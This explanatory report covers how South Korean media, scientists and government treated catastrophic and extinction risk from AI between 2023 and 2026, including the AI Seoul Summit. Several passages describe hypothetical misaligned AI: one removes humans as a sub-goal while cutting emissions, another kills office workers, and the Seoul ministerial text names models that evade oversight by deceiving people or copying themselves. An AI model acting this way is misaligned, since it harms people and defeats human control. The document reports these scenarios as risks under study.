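# Catastrophic and existential AI risk in South Korean public discussion

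## What is catastrophic AI risk, and how did the subject reach South Korea?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or the breakdown of a whole society. A small group of researchers had discussed it for years before 2023, when hundreds of scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies raised it with governments and the press. South Korea joined the diplomacy that followed, co-hosting the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI safety, in May 2024. It opened a state AI Safety Institute that November. The subject became headline news in South Korea in September 2026, after the heads of American companies called for slower AI development. By 1 October the Korean government had made clear that it would not slow its own AI development. It is harder to establish how much attention Koreans gave the subject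 in the years between, and why, partly because the vocabulary changed when it was translated into Korean.

### Terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or society-wide breakdown, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Some risks fit both definitions. But an engineered plague that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic and not existential, because humanity could recover. An irreversible transfer of power to machines would be existential even if nobody died.

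Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. By this method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance to 800 million. But there is no past case of human extinction from which to estimate its probability, so the percentages people give are personal judgements. Lee's article for the daily Segye Ilbo, *AI 멸망론에도 속도전…달리는 말에서 내려올 수 있을까* (이, 2026), reported two of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI", told the BBC that a 10% estimate was "not unreasonable".

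Critics think the focus on existential AI risk misdirects attention. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, along with definitions of AI that rely on consciousness or human-like motives. They want regulators to look first at how companies and states use AI now, and at who owns the infrastructure. They searched in September 2024 and kept only papers in English, so their review does not cover Korean-language scholarship or the incidents of 2026.

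Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence (초지능, *chojineung*) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for telling it apart from very capable frontier AI, and Korean speakers use the word somewhat loosely.

### Misuse and loss of control

AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. People might use it to do harm, for instance by geting its help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Or an AI system might act in ways that its operators never wanted and can no longer stop. In September 2026, the popular news site Wikitree relayed a BBC account of three ways AI could cause human extinction. Chae (채, 2026), in *인류가 'AI' 때문에 멸종한다면... 구체적인 멸종 이유 3가지*, listed the hacking of infrastructure, the release of biological weapons, and an AI so fixed on a mistaken goal that it wipes people out as collateral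 damage. The third is a failure of control, while either a criminal or an uncontrolled system could carry out the first two.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Engineers have to express that intention as instructions or as a score to maximise, and a capable system may follow the instructions literally or raise the score in ways nobody would have accepted. It may also form intermediate goals to help it reach the one it was given.

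Lee (이, 2026) explained the problem in a column for the technology site iNews24, *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* ("AI answered: get rid of humans"), using an example credited to Hinton. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. The system identifies people as the main source of emissions and, without malice, adopts their removal as a sub-goal because it is the most complete solution.

Another Korean writer doubts that "loss of control" is the right description of what has happened so far. The OhmyNews essay *'AI 개발 속도를 늦추자' 그 전에 따져봐야 할 것* compares AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to a man whose employer gives him a key, a hammer and a ladder and orders him to get into a room by any means. If he breaks the window, he has not invented a purpose of his own. People likewise gave the agents their goals, tools and permissions, so the essay argues that bad design should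 be suspected first. This is a fair point about blame, but bad design can still be dangerous, and alignment researchers worry about badly specified goals in highly capable systems.

### The warnings of 2023

Three texts made these ideas widely known, and they differ considerably in their proposals and in how frightening their language is.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model of the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors were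 to check compliance. The letter covers propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the signatories ask whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It does not use the word "extinction". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the organisation did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale. The institute offered translations of the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Korean.

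On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement proposes no measures and sets no deadline. The organisers kept it short deliberately, writing in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might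 "open up discussion".

Even in the United States, the statement received only limited prominence. A CNN media newsletter complained that week that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline", and that some large outlets left it off their home pages. This was one journalist's impression, with no count of the coverage to support it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that thin coverage in Seoul was peculiar to South Korea.

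Governments responded in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including South Korea, and the European Union were represented. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined the "frontier" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with narrow systems that have dangerous abilities. It distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or call for a pause, and they recommended rules that would be "pro-innovation and proportionate".

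The Korean state therefore endorsed a version of the warning that covered catastrophic risk, including loss of control, but left out the most alarming claim. That claim reached Koreans through the press and the scientists and company heads it quoted. The governments at Bletchley also promised to meet again in 2024, and that meeting took place in Seoul.

### The Korean words

The literal translation of "existential risk" is 실존적 위험 (*siljonjeok wiheom*). Koreans know 실존 from 실존주의, the word for existentialism, so readers new to the term may think of a personal crisis of meaning before human extinction.

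Headline writers in the autumn of 2026 chose blunter words. One term was 인류 멸종론 (*illyu myeoljongnon*), the extinction argument. 멸종 is the ordinary word for what happened to the dinosaurs, and the ending 론 means "argument" or "theory" and marks a disputed position. The term therefore presents extinction as one side's opinion, while the English phrase "extinction risk" presents it as a hazard of uncertain size. Lee's explainer in the Segye Ilbo uses AI 멸망론, from a word for the fall of dynasties and nations. The progressive weekly Hankyoreh 21 used 파멸, "ruin", in the headline *인류 파멸이 정녕 걱정되면 당신들 AI 권력부터 나눠라* (2026), which is addressed to AI leaders and means "If you truly fear humanity's ruin, share your AI power first".

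The slowdown argument is called 속도조절론 (*sokdo jojeollon*) in Korean, literally "pace-adjustment argument". Korean journalists had long used the term in domestic politics, for example for demands to raise the minimum wage more gradually. It suggests that people agree on the direction and disagree only about the pace, so it is milder than "pause" or "moratorium". By mid-September 2026 it was the standard name for Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI, as in *AI 속도조절론, 기업가의 '숨은 계산'을 의심해야 하는 까닭*, an OhmyNews essay suspicious of the companies' motives. The headline of a wire story by Oh and Yoon (오 and 윤, 2026), *"이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"…빅테크 덮친 'AI 속도조절' 딜레마*, combined extinction, pace adjustment and the question of whether China would slow down.

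What anyone would be slowing often stays unclear. The OhmyNews essay on agents distinguishes four possibilities:

- making the underlying language models more capable;
- letting agents decide more steps without asking a person;
- connecting models to the internet, payment systems, machines or weapons;
- granting permission to change files, run programs or spend money.

A government could restrain the last three while moving quickly on the first, so a Korean politician who rejects 속도조절 may still accept other restraints.

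The hardest word to interpret is 안전 (*anjeon*), "safety". It covers protection from accidents at work and on the road, and the everyday security of an orderly life. Korean has separate words for information security (보안, *boan*) and national security (안보, *anbo*), though AI stories often mix all three. In his iNews24 column, Lee uses 안전장치, "safety device", for the safeguards that Hinton wants before humans lose control of machines. SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화* (2026) uses the same compound for privacy and security protections in a public AI service that will book train tickets. A count of Korean articles containing "AI 안전" would therefore overstate interest in extinction risk, perhaps by a lot.

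### The Korean actors

The Ministry of Science and ICT writes most AI policy. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister. The National AI Strategy Council, a presidential body, sets strategy and settles disputes between ministries. Ha Jung-woo, its full-time vice chair, returned to government on 31 August 2026 after leaving to run for parliament. At his first press conference, he described AI as a matter of *anbo* (security), citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found a software flaw people had missed for 27 years (Choi and Ahn [최 and 안], 2026, *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*). The Council's stated aim, the "AI top three" (AI 3강), is to make South Korea the third AI power after the United States and China.

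South Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) evaluates the risks of advanced AI. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory.

Five companies recur in the debate:

- Naver runs the country's main search portal and builds its own language models; Ha led AI research there before he entered government.
- Samsung makes phones and memory chips, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors need, and its affiliate Samsung SDS has a part in a government plan to supply AI processors to Korean users from 2027.
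- LG develops the EXAONE models through LG AI Research, which Bae headed before he became minister.
- SK Telecom, the largest mobile operator, builds language models and belongs to the same group as SK hynix, a leading HBM supplier.
- Upstage is a start-up that makes language models under its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon.

Korean news organisations have fairly stable political reputations, though the labels are rough and individual columnists depart from them.

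| Outlet | Kind | Usual leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosun Ilbo, JoongAng Ilbo, Dong-A Ilbo | National dailies | Conservative |
| Hankyoreh, Kyunghyang Shinmun | National dailies | Progressive |
| Hankook Ilbo | National daily | Centrist |
| Segye Ilbo | National daily | Conservative |
| Maeil Business Newspaper, Korea Economic Daily | Business dailies | Pro-business |
| ETNews, iNews24 | Technology press | Close to industry concerns |
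| OhmyNews | Website that takes articles from citizen reporters | Progressive |
| Yonhap, Newsis | News agencies | Yonhap receives state funds; Newsis is private |
| KBS, MBC | Public broadcasters | Parties dispute both; MBC has a liberal reputation |
| SBS | Commercial broadcaster | No firm party label |

### Chronology, 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
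- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 1–2 November 2023: South Korea joins the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain co-host the AI Seoul Summit.
- 27 November 2024: The Korean AISI opens.
- September 2025: The National AI Strategy Council begins work.
- January 2026: The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, takes effect.
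- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development of frontier AI, and Altman agrees.
- 1 October 2026: The Council holds a seminar on the slowdown argument, where Ha calls safe frontier AI capability a necessity, according to Seo (서, 2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*.
- 6 November 2026: The Council approves seven task forces, one of them on superintelligence, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*.
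- 25 November 2026: Bae convenes a strategy meeting on AI that decides and acts by itself, according to OhmyNews' *배경훈 부총리 "AI 자율화 시대가 국가 경쟁력 좌우"*.

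## How did Korean news and commentators treat the extinction warnings before 2026?

Korean newspapers reported the extinction warnings soon after they came out, usually as foreign news. At least five researchers at Korean institutions signed the best known of them, and at least one scholar argued in the press that AI was slipping out of human control. Most AI coverage was about other things, mainly companies, chips and share prices. Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles on extinction, so the evidence on how much coverage it received comes from studies designed for other purposes.

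### The largest study of Korean coverage

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, analysed 56,468 news articles and 68,393 reader comments about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Both researchers are at KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, and Kim also works for Kakao, an internet company with its own AI products. The articles came from 115 outlets and appeared on Naver between 1 January 2023 and 30 June 2024, a period that includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Naver is a sensible source because 69% of Korean users reach their news through search engines and aggregators, compared with an average of 33% across 46 countries.

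To study how a hazard becomes a public worry, Kim and Jung used the "social amplification of risk framework", which Kasperson and colleagues set out in 1988. In this framework, the process begins with a signal, such as an accident or a scientist's warning. The signal then passes through "amplification stations", including newspapers, experts, government agencies, civic groups and friends. Each station passes on some parts and drops others, so the hazard may look larger or smaller by the time it reaches the public. People react to the version they receive, and their reactions can spread to people and industries with no link to the original event.

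On this account, a hazard that experts consider minor can become a national scare, and an expert's alarm can fade before it reaches anyone. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a signal that could grow or fade in this way. Kim and Jung treated Korean news and the comments below it as separate stations, and asked whether journalists and readers focused on the same risks.

They split the articles into 1,781,121 sentences, because a single article can cover several subjects, but kept each comment whole. They took up to ten comments per article, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes, and removed any of three words or fewer. That left 46,662 comments. Even before this selection, the articles averaged little more than one comment each, so the typical AI story cannot have provoked much discussion on Naver.

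They then sorted the material with BERT topic modelling. BERT is a language model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. The software groups similar sentences into clusters and identifies words that are frequent in one cluster but rare in the others. The researchers then name each cluster. Kim and Jung merged similar clusters until they had no more than 60. The software does not search for extinction or any other preset subject, so a theme appears only if enough people wrote about it in similar words.

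These were the six largest topics in each set, paired here only by rank:

| News topic | Share of sentences | Comment topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise business | 3.4% | Short selling | 8.1% |
| Generative AI and robots | 2.2% | iPhone and Galaxy | 6.5% |
| Game changer of the generative AI era | 1.8% | ICT companies | 3.1% |
| Samsung and Hynix | 1.5% | Game regulation | 3.0% |
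| Changes in the stock market | 1.4% | Cryptocurrencies and damages | 2.8% |
| Stock investment | 1.3% | Mobility | 2.7% |

Together the six news topics make up 11.6% of the sentences, and the six comment topics make up 26.2% of the comments. Money is a recurring subject in both columns. The largest comment topic is short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. Small investors, whom Koreans call "ants", suspected short sellers of exploiting AI news. Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the twelve topics or the smaller ones that Kim and Jung mention, such as information security in the news, or fake news, marriage and the usefulness of learning English in the comments.

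This is good evidence that extinction was not a leading subject, but only weak evidence that it was absent. The smallest news topic in the table contains 22,550 sentences, or roughly 700 articles at the sample's average of about 32 sentences each. Korean outlets could therefore have published several hundred articles entirely about extinction without the theme reaching the top six.

One of the quoted comments shows how the method can hide a theme. A reader called ChatGPT a human-made disaster and was reminded of the *Terminator* films and of a world where machines "overpower humans and keep them as servants". The software grouped this comment under cryptocurrencies and damages, perhaps because "disaster" is one of that cluster's typical words.

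### The comparison with 22 known risks

Kim and Jung also looked for particular risks. They took 22 from a study by Beltran and colleagues of official guidelines on using generative AI in five countries, South Korea among them. They converted the name and definition of each risk into a list of numbers, as they had done with the sentences, and measured how closely it matched each topic. The measure is cosine similarity:

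similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A represents the risk and B the topic. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Kim and Jung consider values of 0.5 or higher meaningful.

| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
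| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage (0.482) |

"Misuse" here means plagiarism, cheating and unequal access to the technology, not biological weapons. The definition of "governance" includes "human control over AI behaviour", but also covers incompatible systems, fragmented data and public trust. So neither term is a sign of concern about catastrophe. The list of 22 does not include extinction or mass death, so this test could not have detected them however often journalists wrote about them.

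The Korean government's guidelines gave the most weight to leaks of sensitive information (41.7%) and hallucination (25%), the tendency of chatbots to produce false statements. The guidelines cover everyday chatbot use, so there is no reason to expect them to discuss human extinction.

Kim and Jung thought the press had limited influence on its readers, because the topics that journalists promoted often did not come up in the comments. They expected public debate to settle on changes in industry rather than AI ethics or global regulation. That was a reasonable prediction in early 2025, but it did not match the debate in the autumn of 2026 well.

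### What the search term left out

Every article in the sample contains one of two Korean phrases for "generative AI", 생성형AI or 생성형 인공지능. A report on Hinton's fears that used only the terms "AI", "ChatGPT" or "superintelligence" would not be in it. Companies and journalists use "generative AI" mainly for a class of products, so the search favours articles about product launches, earnings and investment. Extinction warnings usually concern AI in general, or systems that nobody has built yet.

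The study therefore probably understates how much attention Koreans gave to extinction, though by an unknown amount. Kim and Jung also point out that people who comment on news articles are responding to an agenda set by editors, and they recommend studying X, Facebook and YouTube as well. Their data would not include, for example, a Korean who worried about extinction after watching a lecture on YouTube.

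### Other counts

BigKinds, a searchable archive of Korean news, is the obvious place to count articles on AI and extinction, but no published count from it appears to exist for 2023 to 2025. According to BigKinds' *KINDS user manual*, the archive held 54 outlets in 2019 and offered a tool for following a keyword over time. To make a count, a researcher would have to combine "AI" with 멸종, 멸망, 파멸, 초지능 and 실존적 위험, then read a sample of the results to remove film reviews and articles about endangered animals.

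Studies of framing, the angle from which journalists present a subject, do not fill the gap either. *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Mikyung Chang at Korea University. Chang collected 684 articles published between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2023 in the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh, and kept 584 after removing those with little to do with AI. Two coders assigned each article to a "development" frame (growth, competitiveness, better health care) or a "crisis" frame (ethical problems and harms).

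The Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, while the Hankyoreh was more likely to use the crisis frame. The period Chang studied suits this question well because it includes both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Her categories are less helpful, because the crisis frame covers privacy, lost jobs, fake news and manipulation, and Dolan describes no separate category for extinction. An article about extinction and one about privacy would both have counted as "crisis". Readers of the Hankyoreh evidently saw more worry about AI than readers of the Chosun Ilbo, but not necessarily more worry about extinction.

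*언론은 인공지능(AI)을 어떻게 다루는가?* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2022) compares Korean and American coverage of AI, but it was published eight months before ChatGPT's release, too early to cover the reaction to any of these warnings.

### Who signed in 2023

Some Korean scientists took the extinction warning seriously enough to sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories include three KAIST professors: Jinwoo Shin, who holds an endowed chair; Alice Oh, of the School of Computing; and Dae-Shik Kim, of electrical engineering, who is also a newspaper columnist. Two more signatories worked at other Korean institutions, Namkug Kim at Asan Medical Center and Zelalem Jembre at Keimyung University. Younghyun Chung signed as chief executive of the AI company Corca, and Kimin Lee as a researcher at Google.

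The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names should be genuine. The signing dates are less certain because the list stayed open, but Shin was on the Center for AI Safety's page by 31 May 2023, the day after publication. The organisers recorded each signatory's employer but not their nationality, so a signatory with a Korean name at an American university may not be Korean.

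The list has five signatories from Korean institutions and about eight from Japan, which has more than twice the population, so Korea had at least as many signatories per person. Korea differs more clearly from other countries in who signed. The displayed names include a member of the US Congress, a former prime minister of Nepal and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, but no Korean minister or member of the National Assembly, and no one from Naver, Samsung, LG or SK.

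A signature on a one-sentence statement also reveals little about what a person believes, since someone could sign in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. Kim Dae-shik has since been the most explicit of the Korean signatories. In his September 2026 column *Would you press the AI button with humanity on the line?*, he argued that no rational person would accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction in return for immense wealth. He may or may not have reasoned this way when he signed three years earlier.

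How many Koreans signed the pause letter of March 2023 is unclear.

Korean readers did not necessarily learn that any Koreans had signed the extinction statement. Asia Business Daily's *"Prevent Human Extinction Due to AI"... US AI Experts Warn* described the signatories as AI scientists in the United States. It named Sam Altman, executives of Microsoft and Google, and a former United Nations disarmament official, but no Koreans, though Shin's name may not yet have been on the page when the journalist wrote. It also did not mention Hinton or Bengio, who headed the list and whose support gave the statement most of its authority.

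The article moved quickly from extinction to misinformation, bias and lost jobs, and then to Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, whose market value had briefly passed $1 trillion that day. It described the earlier pause letter as a statement by Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others. It also repeated the New York Times's observation that industry leaders were in the odd position of calling their own products dangerous. The article covered the events in America fairly well but included no views from Korean scientists or officials.

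### Korean replies

Some Koreans responded to the warnings under their own names. After the Bletchley summit, Chung (정, 2023) interviewed several experts for *The threat from AI is real* in the English-language Korea JoongAng Daily. Choi Byeong-ho, an AI specialist at Korea University, was the most worried.

Choi criticized the AI bills then before the National Assembly, which all followed the principle of developing first and regulating later, with an exception for products that lawmakers deemed harmful to human life. He thought this was dangerous because AI programs were growing too fast for humans to oversee completely. He explained that a system can set its own subtasks and that nobody can see how it chooses them. His example was nearly the same as the carbon-emissions story that the 2026 iNews24 column credits to Hinton, but it takes place in an office, and the AI decides to kill the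 workers.

Choi was right that people could not see how an AI system reached its decisions, which he said was the frightening part, but no system in 2023 could have carried out the killing in his example. His conclusion follows only if a system that nobody understands also controls something that can hurt people. Choi addressed this by pointing to a bill by Ahn Cheol-soo, a former technology entrepreneur and presidential candidate, which banned AI that clearly threatened human dignity or basic rights and put development first in all other cases. Those cases could include systems that make decisions about energy, drinking water, medicine and nuclear power stations, where Choi warned that a failure might do harm on "an irrecoverable scale".

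He thought the future was coming "regardless" and did not ask for a halt. He believed people should decide together what they wanted from that future, but that development was moving too fast to give them enough time.

Lim Yun-jin, a professor of AI engineering at Sookmyung Women's University, argued instead that AI will be biased because the people who program it are, and that no standard exists for making it unbiased. She also described a self-driving car with two passengers that is about to hit a car with three, and asked what its makers should program it to do if braking would save the three but kill the two. Her questions would matter even if AI never became much more capable than it was in 2023. They appeared in an article about threats to humanity because the journalist had moved on from extinction to whether AI can behave ethically.

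Naver's executives wanted the government to put development ahead of regulation. In June 2023, lawyers at the Seoul firm Shin & Kim said that the government meant to build up the industry first. They also described a general fear of falling behind the United States and China and losing "AI sovereignty". The government planned to spend 1.2 trillion won ($910 million) on AI in 2024, 15% more than in 2023.

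Choi said that AI might escape control, and the reply that South Korea might lose a race did not address his concern. Both can be true, and a country that accepted both would still have to decide which mattered more. In Chung's article, nobody who favoured light regulation argued that extinction was impossible, or even unlikely. Nor did anyone argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a view already familiar among American and European critics. An English-language newspaper covers only a small part of a national debate, and Koreans may well have made these arguments in Korean-language columns at the time.

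Policy researchers were writing about loss of control in Korean by late 2024. Noh, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI risks for the Software Policy & Research Institute in *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*. They considered malicious use and malfunction the urgent problems because both were already causing harm. They added that more powerful frontier models were likely to bring further dangers, including systems that people cannot control. The science ministry's technology fund paid for the survey, though the researchers note that their views may differ from the ministry's.

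Korea AISI took a similar approach in slides from 2025, which listed eight questions that AI raises. Seven were about issues such as fairness, copyright, accountability and cultural diversity. The eighth was whether humans will be able to control general-purpose AI in the future. Specialists did raise loss of control, but as one concern among many and in much calmer words than "extinction".

### A relayed story: the "99.9%" estimate

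Most Koreans who read about extinction in these years would have done so in articles more like Asia Business Daily's *99.9% Chance of Human Extinction Within 100 Years*. The June 2024 article is about Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in the United States, and its source is the American website Business Insider.

According to the newspaper, Yampolskiy argues that humanity will survive only if people can write extremely complex software without bugs for the next hundred years, which he thinks they cannot do. Existing models have already had accidents, and users have tricked them into breaking their own rules. A system smarter than its makers would be even harder to predict. He foresees three possible outcomes: AI kills everyone, everyone suffers terribly, or people lose all sense of purpose. The article ends with an open letter from current and former employees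 of OpenAI and Google, who complained that companies could not be trusted to supervise themselves and that existing whistleblower protections did not cover their case.

The short article contains a fair amount of information, and the open letter was newsworthy. But a crucial sentence is wrong in the English version. Just after saying that models have misbehaved, Yampolskiy appears to say that probably no language model has ever succeeded in doing something its developers did not intend, which is the opposite of what his argument requires.

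More seriously, readers could not judge the number, because nobody in the article disputes it or explains how Yampolskiy arrived at it. The obvious objection is that all large programs contain bugs and engineers repair them. To answer it, Yampolskiy needs a further premise, that nobody could repair anything after the first serious failure of a very powerful system. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

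Readers also did not learn that the 99.9% estimate is extreme even among people who are worried about AI. If the risk were the same every year, a 99.9% chance of extinction over a century would mean about 6.7% a year, or about 50% over a decade. Hubinger's ten-year estimate of 10% or more is already considered alarming, and its lower end is a fifth of that 50%.

The newspaper quoted no Koreans and did not discuss what the claim might mean for the AI bills in the National Assembly. It also did not mention the AI Seoul Summit, held in its own city about two weeks earlier. A Korean reader could finish the article believing that an American professor had made a chilling prediction and that South Korea could do nothing about it, and could easily forget the warning by the next day.

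This is a single article from a business newspaper, and other outlets may have done better. But the same newspaper had also left out Korean voices and opposing arguments when it covered the extinction statement. Both articles contain the words "generative AI", at least in English, so Kim and Jung's search may well have found them. If it did, the articles' sentences are among the 1.8 million, but are too few to form their own topic.

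### Harari and the translated books

The main arguments were available in Korean well before ChatGPT. Translations of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* appeared in 2017, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2021. All three discuss at length how a highly capable AI might escape human control. It is unclear how far Korean reviewers engaged with that argument.

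The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, a much more famous author, brought a milder version of the warning to Seoul in March 2025. He came to promote *Nexus*, his history of information networks, which Gimmyoung publishes in Korean, and to speak at a forum of the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism. Park (2025) covered his press conference for the Korea Herald, another English-language newspaper, in *Historian Yuval Harari warns of paradox of trust behind AI race*.

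Harari told the journalists that AI is an agent, not a tool. A knife or an atomic bomb does nothing until a person decides to use it, whereas an AI weapon can choose its own targets and an AI system can invent new weapons. He said that anyone who expects to control AI like earlier inventions has misunderstood it. He also described a "paradox of trust" in which the heads of AI companies distrust one another and fear above all that a competitor will win and dominate the world, yet place enormous trust in the machines they are building.

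This comes close to the argument that dominated Korean headlines eighteen months later, when company heads said that they wanted to slow down but could not do so alone. Park's March 2025 article does not develop it much, and moves on to social media, the future of work and the Korean president's attempt to impose martial law the previous December. The subheading refers to threats to "democracy, truth and equality", and the word "extinction" does not appear in the article. Park quotes no Korean scientist or critic on whether Harari was right, which is unsurprising because she was reporting a book launch, not writing a review.

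### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This went further than the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter. The new statement was also more explicit, as its signatories named human extinction among their concerns.

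Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported the call for a ban on superintelligence, drawing on CNBC, Reuters and the Financial Times. As the headline suggests, the newspaper was most interested in the unusual mix of signatories. More than 800 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio, an Apple co-founder, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. The article was clearer than the one about Yampolskiy. It defined superintelligence, reported the conditions for lifting the ban and listed the signatories' other worries, including lost civil rights and threats to national security. Again, it included no Korean views and no opposition to a ban. This time the phrase "generative AI" did not appear, so a search like Kim and Jung's would have missed the article.

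The newspaper named only thirteen of the more than 800 signatories. None of the thirteen was Korean, though Koreans may have been among the rest. Two were Chinese. They were Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who had also signed the extinction statement in 2023. For Korean readers these were arguably the most important names in the article, because the usual argument against restraint was that the United States and China would race ahead, and both men were prominent scientists in Beijing asking for work on superintelligence to stop. Asia Business Daily mentioned the rivalry between the two powers in the same sentence as the Chinese signatures, but did not discuss what the signatures might mean for South Korea.

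## What did the AI Seoul Summit promise, and how was it received in Korea?

The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Governments adopted three texts, and sixteen companies signed a fourth. Ministers described severe AI risks more precisely than the Bletchley governments had, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. For the Korean government, giving innovation and inclusion the same weight as safety was at least as important. Two of the sixteen companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, were Korean. Within a month, Naver published a framework that treated loss of human control as a serious risk, but the 2026 revision does not mention it.

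### The governments' texts

At a video conference on 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. All three texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

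| Text | Adopted by | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | "the broad range of risks from AI"; no severe risk named |
| Statement of Intent | The same leaders | "AI harms and safety incidents"; no severe risk named |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" from chemical or biological weapons, and from models that "evade human oversight" |
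| Seoul commitments | 16 companies | "severe risks" that a company would deem "intolerable" |

The ministers recognised two severe risks. A model might help "non-state actors" make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley governments had mentioned problems of control without explaining what these might look like. The Seoul list is more useful because engineers can test for the behaviours on it, for example by giving a model access to a second computer and seeing whether it copies itself there.

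In other respects the ministers' wording is weaker. They replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and did not define it by a number of deaths or amount of damage. Their severe risks do not include cyberattacks, one of the main worries at Bletchley. Neither group of governments mentioned extinction.

The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civic groups to define the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

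The leaders' declaration is much vaguer than the ministers' statement and leaves out the dangerous scenarios that the ministers described. In it, the leaders supported safety institutes, called for compatible rules between countries and noted that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility". In the annex, they proposed an international network for safety research and wanted governments to share information about models, monitor incidents and create joint tests. According to *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, in Asia Economy (published in English as the Asia Business Daily), South Korea's presidential office was proud that heads of state had adopted the Seoul Declaration, while Bletchley had produced only a ministerial one.

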